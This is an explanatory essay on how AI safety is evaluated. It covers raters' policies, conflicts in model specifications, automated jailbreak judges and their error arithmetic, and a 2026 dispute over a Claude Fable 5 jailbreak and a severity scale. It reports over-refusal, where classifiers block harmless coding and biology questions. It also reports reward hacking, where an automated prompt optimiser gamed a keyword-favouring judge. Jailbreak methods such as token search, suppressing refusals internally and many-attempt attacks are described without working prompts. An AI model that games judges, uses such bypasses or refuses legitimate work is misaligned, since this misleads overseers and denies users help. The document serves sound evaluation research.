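Agreement among raters shows only that they can apply a policy consistently. Suleymanov and colleagues describe a healthcare company that wants its chatbot to explain general wellness but never to diagnose. Many existing safety filters would block both. Suppose one team of raters applies the company's policy to an answer about sleeping better, and another team applies a policy that bans all medical advice. Each team could reach perfect internal agreement, a kappa of 1, yet the two teams would give opposite verdicts on the same answer. At least one policy is wrong for this company, but the agreement figures can't show which.

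Changing the policy also changes verdicts in practice. *CourtGuard*'s automated judge consults written policies before it decides. On 300 responses from an existing dataset, one version of the judge matched the human labels 84% of the time when it used a summary of the MLCommons policy. When it could also consult OpenAI's usage policies, with nothing else changed, it matched them 88.7% of the time, a net gain of 14 matching verdicts.

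Suleymanov and colleagues also used the judge to look for mistakes in the dataset's labels. In one case, a model had recommended cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes, and the dataset labeled the answer safe. The researchers call this an error because the MLCommons policy forbids presenting misleading information as fact. Most people would probably agree with them, but the label is only an error if the people who wrote it were trying to apply a similar rule. If they were looking for answers that help with crimes, they may have applied their own rule correctly.

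Suleymanov and colleagues acknowledge that a model which follows a constitution to the letter is "only as good as the constitution itself", and warn that a broad or badly written constitution could lead to automated censorship. A fixed policy reduces disagreement among raters because whoever writes the policy makes the decision instead.

### Conflicts within and between specifications

The people who write specifications sometimes disagree with each other, and even one person's rules can conflict. Suppose the publisher's specification requires the chatbot to answer questions about the plot truthfully and also forbids it to reveal the murderer. If the butler is the murderer and a reader asks whether he did it, the chatbot can't follow both rules.

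*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for conflicts like this by generating more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between competing values and comparing the responses of twelve leading models. The researchers found principles that contradicted each other, wording open to several readings, and guidance too coarse to distinguish a good answer from a better one. When models disagreed strongly about a scenario, they broke the specification 5 to 13 times as often.

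Developers can find weak passages in a model's written rules by running many scenarios through several models. To save time, people then study only the scenarios where the answers diverge. The method could miss some problems, because models with similar training might all misread a rule in the same way. Models from different developers also ranked values differently, even when their training had similar objectives. Two companies can therefore both say they want a helpful and harmless assistant and end up with assistants that have different priorities.

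Such conflicts affect training too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict or leave gaps, the people and algorithms that rank a model's answers have to decide which answer is better. For example, if the publisher never says whether the chatbot may confirm a correct guess, a rater will decide instead.

*SpecEval* (2025) measured how well models follow the rules their developers publish. One model from each company answered test questions and then judged whether its answers complied with that company's specification. Anthropic's model scored 0.816, OpenAI's 0.759 and Google's 0.64. These models are now old, and the ranking doesn't compare the companies fairly, because a vague or undemanding specification is easier to satisfy. But even the highest-scoring model judged that almost a fifth of its answers broke its developer's rules. The score doesn't indicate whether the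 answer, the judgement or the rule was at fault.

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) checks whether a model specification demands incompatible behaviour before anyone uses it to train or test a model. This avoids having to know which version of the specification a developer used to train a particular model. Outsiders don't have that information, and a model that appears to break a rule may have learned from an older version.

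### Who should decide

At present, developers usually resolve these conflicts, for good reasons. They can see how people use and misuse their models, they can change a rule quickly, and they take much of the blame when something goes wrong. Some questions also have factual answers that most people don't know. A public vote couldn't establish whether a chemical synthesis would work, for example, and one practitioner whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed said that judging an answer about poison gas requires a professional.

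A developer's staff are often experts in only part of the problem. Majumdar and colleagues report that most employees who do red teaming have little training in languages, history, law or ethics. They are well placed to judge whether code is dangerous, but have no special authority on whether a joke demeans people they have never met.

The argument for involving the public is that other people have to live with the results. One practitioner in the interview study was building a dataset about social stigmas. His team collected examples from people and from the literature, then kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to them and to people living in the United States. People who face the stigmas the team dropped might have chosen differently. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the judgement of people in a group targeted by hate speech is more legitimate as well as better informed.

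Consulting the public is difficult. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which proposes a public form of red teaming, notes that outside testing has broad support but that few people have tried to organise it on a large scale. Hiring a crowd doesn't guarantee a representative group. Ganguli and colleagues recruited only in the United States, and 66% of the testers who answered a survey had at least a college degree, about twice the national share. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research showing that such consultations tend to collect people's opinions without giving them any power over the decision.

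The affected people may also want different things. A strict filter on chemistry protects everyone who might be near an attack, but it also blocks answers that chemists need for their work. Neither group can claim to speak for the public. A simple majority could also ignore a small group that suffers most of the harm.

Who should decide what counts as an aligned answer probably depends on why people disagree. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't help make nerve gas, so most disputes about that topic are about facts, and experts should have the larger say. With stereotypes or politics, the facts matter less and the developer has a weaker claim to decide alone. Some cases fall in between, such as how strict the chemistry filter should be. Experts can estimate how many attacks and how much research each setting would prevent, but their expertise doesn't settle how to weigh one against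 the other.

### Scoring the request and the response separately

Some disagreements disappear when raters answer smaller questions. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe a method they use at Scale AI, which tests models for developers and governments. Cybersecurity is a good place to try it because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things.

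Graders first score what the user asked for, before they see the answer, because the same prompt looks more malicious when the answer is dangerous than when it is harmless. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still need. Someone who receives an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while someone who receives working code only has to find a target.

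Oathout and colleagues use the two scores together to determine how serious a problem is. If a model provides a working scanner for finding weaknesses in software, they rate the problem as medium when the user wanted to check their own code and critical when the user named a victim. To catch over-refusal as well, they write requests about one topic in four ways, check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises, and count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

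Scoring the request and the response separately should prevent the mistake Oesterling and colleagues found, where raters condemned a harmless reply because the user had said something harmful. It also makes the fictional bomb instructions easier to handle, because the request can get a high score and the response a low one. Attackers sometimes split a task across several innocent-looking questions, so the graders score the conversation as a whole.

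The method requires two verdicts instead of one. The publisher paid for 3,000 verdicts at $1 each, so adding a second set would raise its original bill from $11,400 to $14,400. The method also doesn't settle the aims, because somebody still has to decide how much help is too much for each kind of request. Oathout and colleagues advise teams to agree on this before they start testing. Two raters might easily agree that the sleepless reader asked for the murderer's name and received a strong hint. The publisher would then have to decide whether a strong hint is a failure, but it could do so once, in its specification, instead of leaving the decision to each rater.

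## How automated judges decide what counts as a successful attack

Large tests produce more answers than researchers can usually afford to have people read. For *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues spent $2,500, or about $1.84 an answer, to have five people rate each of 1,361 answers to forbidden requests. Their automated judge scored a dozen jailbreaks on 313 requests for less than $1, while human review of the same 3,756 answers would have cost about $6,900. Most researchers therefore use a program as the judge, and different programs measure different things.

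### What each kind of judge measures

A word list is the automated judge that takes the least compute. Wan and colleagues tested a list of 37 phrases typical of refusals, such as "I cannot" and "As an AI", which counts an attack as successful if none of them appears in the answer. This measures only whether the model refused, and does so roughly. The list includes the word "never", so it would treat "The butler did it, because he never forgave the colonel" as a refusal. It would also count a harmless remark about the weather as a successful attack. Souly and colleagues found that a word list overrated jailbreaks by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with human ratings.

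A safety classifier estimates whether a piece of text is unsafe. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that an answer can be toxic without helping the attacker, and that a dangerous answer can use neutral language. Wan and colleagues dropped a toxic-language classifier from their comparison after it flagged 3 of 1,040 answers, none of which was a successful attack. The classifier from *HarmBench* instead reads both the answer and a description of the requested behaviour, and decides whether the answer is an example of that behaviour.

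A language-model judge scores answers by the criteria in its prompt. Some prompts contain only an instruction to rate harm from 1 to 5, while others give a long list of rules. Souly and colleagues instruct their judge to check whether the model refused, which scores zero, and then to rate how specific and convincing the answer was.

### Doing what was asked and causing harm

An answer can do what the attacker asked and still be harmless. In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, a model asked for fake news wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding somebody's underwear. Two safety classifiers flagged it for violence, but the *HarmBench* classifier and one language-model judge treated it as a parody.

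*HarmBench* counts a clear attempt as a success even if, for example, the model's malicious code has errors. Its makers wanted to test a model's safeguards separately from its abilities, since a model that tries to write malware and fails is not safe. Souly and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it produces useful information, because that is what an attacker wants. They tried to reproduce an attack that translated requests into another language and had a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4, but got mostly empty or incoherent answers. They also found that the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to make models less capable, even on harmless multiple-choice questions.

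*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a still stricter test, which requires an answer to be relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and reasonably complete. The paper proposes adding this test to checks for refusal, not replacing them. A developer who wants to know whether refusal training worked should count every time the model tried to answer, while someone estimating the danger to the public should count only the answers that work, which will usually be fewer.

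### Eight judges and the same answers

Papers on red teaming often don't define the harm they test for. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 of them and found that only 5 had their own definition, 23 used one from earlier work, and 23 gave none. In 18, the researchers left it to the judging model to decide what was harmful. Some papers fall into more than one group. Only 13 used human judges.

Wan and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving identical answers to eight judges. They took 520 harmful requests from a standard collection and used two attacks on two older Meta models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). One attack was token search, and the other edited the model's internal calculations to suppress refusals. The first author labelled all 1,040 answers to the token-search attack and marked 48 as successes (4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3).

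| Judge (Wan and colleagues) | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Successes missed, of 48 | Failures flagged, of 992 | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta's safety classifier) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 31% |
| *HarmBench* classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation (safety classifier) | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 78% |
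| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 33% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 24% |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 37% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 17% |

The reported success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The eight judges agreed mainly on the easy cases. They gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but 918 of those verdicts were rejections. They split on the other 112 answers, which included 39 of the 48 successes.

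A judge can also get the total right by accident. GPT-4o, using a 1–5 scale with no criteria, flagged 48 answers, the same number as the human annotator, but a third of them were answers the annotator had not flagged.

The *HarmBench* classifier found Llama 2 more vulnerable than Llama 3, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI Moderation found Llama 3 more vulnerable, and that difference was significant. Human labels showed little difference between the two models. The *HarmBench* classifier had missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly those involving fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation had wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's answers, 32 of which contained refusal phrases. OpenAI Moderation reads only the answer, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

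The success rate also depends on the cutoff. From the same scores, Wan and colleagues got a rate of 4.6% when they counted 3 or more out of 5 as a success and 1.3% when they counted only a 5, as some papers do. On the 0–10 scale, moving the cutoff changed the rate only from 5.6% to 6.2%, because GPT-4o scored nearly every answer at one end or the other.

Larger differences between attacks appeared whichever judge was used. Under all eight judges, the attack on the model's internals had a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than token search.

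The study's main weakness is that all the human labels came from one person, who wrote the criteria after a trial run and couldn't always check whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. People often disagree about harm, and if another annotator had not counted the 14 misinformation answers that the *HarmBench* classifier missed as successful attacks, Llama 3's attack success rate would have been 2.3% instead of 5.0%, close to the classifier's figure. The study also used only English requests, and its four language-model judges all used the same model, with prompts that differed in several ways at once. But human disagreement about harm doesn't excuse judge errors such as counting a refusal that mentions a bomb as a successful attack.

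### Why false alarms dominate when successes are rare

The word list correctly flagged 41 of the 48 successes but also flagged 27 failures. Those 27 were fewer than 3% of all failures but 40% of the flags. As a result, the word list counted 68 successes, a rate of 6.5% instead of 4.6%.

The cause is the same arithmetic that makes a safeguard classifier block so many harmless requests. There were about 21 failures for every success, so a small error rate on failures produced many false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula:

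Reported rate = d × p + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the true success rate, d is the share of successes that the judge detects, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. For the word list, d is 41/48, or 85.4%, and f is 27/992, or 2.7%:

0.854 × 0.046 + 0.027 × 0.954 ≈ 0.065

If half of all attacks succeeded and the error rates stayed the same, the word list would report a 44% success rate, and only 3% of its flags would be wrong. If 1% succeeded, it would report about 3.5%, and three quarters of its flags would be wrong. If none succeeded, it would still report 2.7%. The word list therefore understates the danger of poorly defended models and overstates the danger of well-defended ones. As a developer makes a chatbot harder to attack, the judge's mistakes eventually account for most of the reported success rate.

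Attacks that make many attempts can also appear to succeed because of the judge's mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined several attacks, including one that makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request and succeeds if the judge flags any answer. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, then 10,000 harmless answers will produce about ten flags, and the attack will appear to have worked even though every answer was harmless. Across all the attacks, people checked 6,642 answers that a version of Souly and colleagues' judge had flagged and found 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%.

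### When the errors become training data

Developers often train on the judge's verdicts, so its mistakes can change the model. If the publisher trained its chatbot on the 68 answers that the word list marked as successful attacks, 27 of them would teach it to avoid answers that were fine. This could make the chatbot refuse more harmless questions. The 7 leaks that the word list missed would go uncorrected.

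An attacking model that learns from rewards can also learn to fool the judge. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) found that training runs rewarded "successes" with no confirmed violation behind them. It lists several possible causes, including judge errors, safeguards that were offline, and proper refusals that the scoring system counted as wins. In a related case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the judge favoured certain keywords, and a program that automatically rewrote prompts began adding a standard preamble full of them to every explanation. This raised the score without improving anything.

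*A Coin Flip for Safety* also tracked attacks as they searched for better prompts, and found that human ratings of how harmful the answers were stayed largely flat. A developer who runs a longer search may therefore get little extra harmful behavior to train against.

### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are flawed, much like comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one. A higher survival rate for the new treatment wouldn't show that it was better. For a fair comparison, they argue, the success rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must estimate its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

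Chouldechova and colleagues found a failure of the first condition in a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for token search. The 89% was based on the best of 392 answers to each request, and the 31% on a single answer. They then tested an older Llama 2 model with no jailbreak, sampling 50 answers to each plain request at a setting that made the wording vary a lot. For 83% of requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of that jailbreak's success may have come from repeated attempts rather than its design.

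A high attack success rate is weak evidence that a model is unsafe if the test requests are poorly chosen. One collection of supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the collection's ten requests about political activities.

Measurement can also fail when the judge makes different mistakes on different models. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, attacks succeed half the time on two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On system A, it detects 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so it reports a success rate of 46%. On system B, the figures are 90% and 30%, so it reports 60%, which makes B look much less safe even though the two are equally vulnerable. Researchers have seen this happen with Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model.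 The way it declined requests often misled judges that rarely made the same mistake on other models.

### Whether a shared benchmark solves the problem

*HarmBench* argued in 2024 that everyone should use the same requests and the same judge, after finding at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers. When the judge was a word list, changing the permitted length of an answer could move success rates by up to 30%. *HarmBench* therefore fixed the requests, the answer length and the judge. Souly and colleagues proposed their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, for similar reasons.

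There is good evidence for both the *HarmBench* classifier and StrongREJECT. The *HarmBench* classifier agreed with people on 93% of its makers' test answers, compared with 70% for a word list. Souly and colleagues found that both judges ranked jailbreaks in nearly the same order as people did. Mu tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. On the larger set, StrongREJECT matched the human labels 89.5% of the time and *HarmBench* 88.3%. The best judge, JADES, reached 92.3%, although its makers had also built that set of answers. Mu replaced the model behind most of the judges with a single newer one, so these results compare the judging methods more than the judges as released.

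Studies that use the same fixed judge at least share a definition of a successful attack, but researchers have to agree on which judge to use. HarmBench counts a failed attempt at writing malware as a successful attack, while StrongREJECT gives higher scores to useful answers, so their success rates can't be compared.

Using the same judge for every model does not guarantee valid measurements. In Wan and colleagues' data, the *HarmBench* classifier, run with the same settings, detected 17 of the 22 successful attacks on Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 on Llama 3, which made Llama 3 look less vulnerable than Llama 2.

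*A Coin Flip for Safety* concludes that judges do little better than chance on attacked models. The *HarmBench* classifier's accuracy fell to 45% in one test. But the researchers tested judges only on answers that another judge had already flagged, then balanced the sample between harmful and harmless ones. This left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result shows that judges are bad at sorting out doubtful answers, which is serious, but it doesn't show that they would do little better than chance on a whole benchmark.

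Judge errors also complicate the results of the newest shared benchmark. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used a panel of automated judges to test eight open models on the same requests with and without jailbreaks. Jailbreaks raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%, but three of the larger models appeared safer under attack. The researchers couldn't tell whether those models were robust, had misunderstood the disguised requests or had benefited from the judges' errors. They found that the judges tended to call safe answers unsafe.

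A panel reduces the influence of any one judge's quirks, but it can't remove mistakes that the judges share. For some kinds of request, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found near-unanimous panels that consistently contradicted the human labels. Developers can also train their models against a fixed judge. *AILuminate* (2025), an earlier MLCommons benchmark, keeps the details of its panel secret for this reason, but this secrecy also makes the panel harder for outsiders to check.

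Shared benchmarks are still clearly better than the practice Wan and colleagues found, in which researchers borrow whatever judge is convenient. They can show that one attack is far stronger than another. They are much less reliable for ranking two models whose scores differ by a few points, unless somebody has checked the judge on each model.

### What validating a judge costs

In principle, a developer can correct for a judge's errors by rearranging the earlier formula:

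True rate = (reported rate − f) / (d − f)

With the word list's figures, this correction turns 6.5% back into 4.6%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a similar correction, with the error rates estimated from a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. It also recommends reporting the uncertainty from using a sample.

Most of the work in checking an automated judge is labelling a sample of answers by hand. For *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 of 32,491 answers, enough to estimate a judge's overall agreement with people to within five percentage points. That margin is larger than the success rate in Wan and colleagues' study. Maple and colleagues also checked their panel against human labels, and they plan a labelling process with better agreement between raters for the next version of their benchmark. Deciding what the labels should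 mean also takes time, and the criteria for *HarmBench* took several months to develop.

Validating a judge gets more expensive as models get safer, because estimating how many successful attacks the judge misses requires finding some. At a 4.6% success rate, a developer would have to label about 2,200 randomly chosen answers to find 100 successes, which would cost about $4,000 at the $1.84 an answer that Souly and colleagues paid. At a 1% success rate, it would take 10,000 answers and over $18,000. Labelling only the answers that the judge flagged is much cheaper, but it reveals only false alarms, not misses.

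The developer would also have to repeat the work for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction worked out on one model can fail on another, and that small samples make corrections unstable. A small sample can also make the judge look more accurate than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that its developers adjusted until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 software projects. On the full set of 54, it matched them 52% of the time.

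Wan and colleagues suggest the cheaper precaution of reporting results from more than one automated judge. A second judge costs almost nothing to run, and if it reverses the ranking of two models, the developer knows the comparison needs human labels. Even if the judges agree, they may be making the same mistake.

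## The dispute over the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak and the scales for rating severity

An attack success rate counts every success equally, whether the model named a fictional murderer or wrote working malware, so someone has to judge severity separately. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was, and the model, one of the most capable in the world, went offline for 18 days.

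### From release to return

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 has extra safeguards to keep that ability from the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch.

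Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of the model's safeguards. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing, so it was unlikely to be biased against the company. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor, in which a person close to the White House said that Amazon had alerted the government. Amazon did not confirm the details.

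At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after Fable 5 became public.

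Two weeks later, on June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a statement by commerce secretary Howard Lutnick that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

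The public therefore had no access to Fable 5 for 18 full days, from June 13 to June 30. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most users had to use a weaker model rather than go without one.

Some of the disruption continued after the model returned. Anthropic's new safeguard classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but the company acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users were complaining of blocked questions about basic biology and tighter restrictions on coding.

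### What the model produced

Nobody disputes that the bypass got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12, Anthropic described them as a small number of minor flaws that were already publicly known. On June 30, it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. The rules that Anthropic published in early July list exploit development among the activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block, so the exploit code looks like a real failure of a safeguard, though perhaps a minor one. Anthropic calls the episode a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work.

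Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried could produce the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model. This is good evidence that the output in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about how far the bypass could have gone. Tests on flaws that less capable models can also find don't show whether the technique would have helped with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it describes all use the examples in Amazon's report.

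Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, also read the report. In *The Atlantic*, as quoted by Willison (2026), she said it showed IT experts getting help to find and patch bugs, which she called "the model working as intended" for defence. She got her copy from Anthropic but said the company was not paying her. Her opinion carries some weight because, unlike most commentators, she had seen the evidence.

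The two sides also give different accounts of what happened before the order. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and was previously the administration's AI czar, wrote on June 13 that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the administration "reluctantly" issued the order. Sacks said he believed this after talking with people inside and outside government, so his account is partly second-hand. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its statements of June 12 and June 30. In the first, it said it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak and believed the order was a misunderstanding.

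The severity of Amazon's bypass may have been only part of the reason for the order. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

### Compared with what?

People who accept Anthropic's account of what Fable 5 produced could still disagree about whether the jailbreak was serious. Anthropic compares the output with what attackers can already get elsewhere. If OpenAI's GPT-5.5 will find the same flaws without a jailbreak, the bypass adds almost no danger. Sacks focuses on the purpose of the safeguards. They separated the public from a model that, he noted, Anthropic itself had wanted the government to regulate as a cyberweapon, and he argued that bypassing them could hardly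 be anything but serious.

The design of the safeguards makes a jailbreak's severity harder to judge. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to be more confident of catching the dangerous ones, and calls these extra refusals a "safety margin". It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak could therefore get past the safeguards without obtaining anything dangerous.

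Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. Its more serious categories are narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones. Anthropic put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 in the minor category. But a developer would still have to investigate whether the method that extracted harmless information would also extract dangerous information.

Anthropic has the stronger argument about how much harm the demonstrated output could do. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. It is harder to judge whether officials were unreasonable on June 12. They had a report of a bypass in a three-day-old model, possibly a suspicion about China, and no agreed way to rate the bypass's severity. They could easily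 have defended a short restriction while they investigated, but it is much harder to defend shutting out every foreign national with a letter that didn't explain why.

### The demand for safeguards that cannot be bypassed

Anthropic argued that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It suspects that no developer can currently build a model that resists every jailbreak, and said so when it launched Fable 5. It aimed to make narrow jailbreaks unimportant and universal ones very difficult to develop, and to catch successful attacks through monitoring. It had also begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, a policy it says has real drawbacks for its relationships with customers.

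Testing can't prove that a model has no jailbreaks. In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), an article for security professionals. The proof extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The intuition is that people can phrase a request in unlimited ways, and a finite list of rules will miss some of them.

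The proof shows that a bypass exists, but not that anyone can find it with little effort or do much harm with it. A safeguard that takes a team of experts ten years to beat would be good enough for most purposes. The proof is therefore a strong argument against demanding perfection, but it does little to justify leaving a known bypass unfixed.

Sacks asked only for a fix to one bypass and said the administration wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had patched it. But withdrawing a model until the developer has fixed each reported bypass could in practice be almost as strict as demanding perfection. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days over one report. At that rate, 20 reports a year would keep a model offline for 360 days. Later fixes might be quicker, because some of those 18 days presumably went on negotiation and review, but developers of popular models can expect a steady supply of reports.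 A workable rule therefore has to distinguish jailbreaks that justify withdrawing a model from those a developer can fix while it stays online.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which makes such a distinction and which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades.

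The new scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). A rater scores the jailbreak on each of four axes.

| Axis | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
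| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills. Capability gain depends on how much the output would help someone who already understands hacking, while ease of weaponisation depends on how good the attacker has to be at using language models.

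The rater adds the four scores, and the total determines an initial level:

Initial level = level assigned to (capability gain + breadth + ease + discoverability)

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Otherwise, raters may raise the initial level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, when a narrow technique has uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software, or when nobody can fix the jailbreak soon.

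Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below, which is a reason for adding the scores, because adding on a logarithmic scale is equivalent to multiplying. Suppose each point represents a threefold increase in danger. A jailbreak with 4 points for capability gain and none elsewhere would be 3⁴, or 81, times as dangerous as one with no points, and so would a jailbreak with one point on each of the four axes (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). But the two deserve the same rating only if a point for discoverability raises the danger as much as a point for capability gain, which Anthropic assumes but doesn't demonstrate.

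*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives a rating of CJS-4 to one of its worked examples, a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Anthropic rates another example, a common database attack taken from ordinary tutorials, CJS-0.

Another set of examples concerns Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, and rates the jailbreak as serious. If a model did the same thing today, the rating would be CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

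On Anthropic's account of the facts, the Amazon bypass would also score zero for capability gain, and therefore CJS-0. On Sacks's account, in which the bypass broke down the barrier to Mythos, it could score very high. Using the scale, the two sides could at least have investigated whether the technique could produce anything that other available models couldn't. But the scale measures danger against existing tools, which is Anthropic's position in the dispute over standards. An official who thinks any hole in the barrier is serious would object to that comparison however the jailbreak was scored.

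### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

On November 10, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had proposed another CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponisation, so the basic approach seems to have survived four months of discussion.

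The clearest change is that the Forum, an industry body, is proposing the scale instead of a single company. An industry body's scale is more likely to be widely used than one company's draft, particularly when that company wrote its draft just after a dispute in which the scale would have supported its case. Rival companies could also describe the same jailbreak in the same terms. But the Forum's members make the models that the ratings will be used to judge, so the change does little to make the ratings more independent.

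### What a shared scale can settle

A common scale is useful even when people disagree about individual scores. Suppose a developer receives two reports at once, one of a public jailbreak that works for many kinds of attack and the other of a laborious trick that gets a single answer available in any textbook. With a scale, staff can decide which to deal with first and briefly explain the choice to a government. Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

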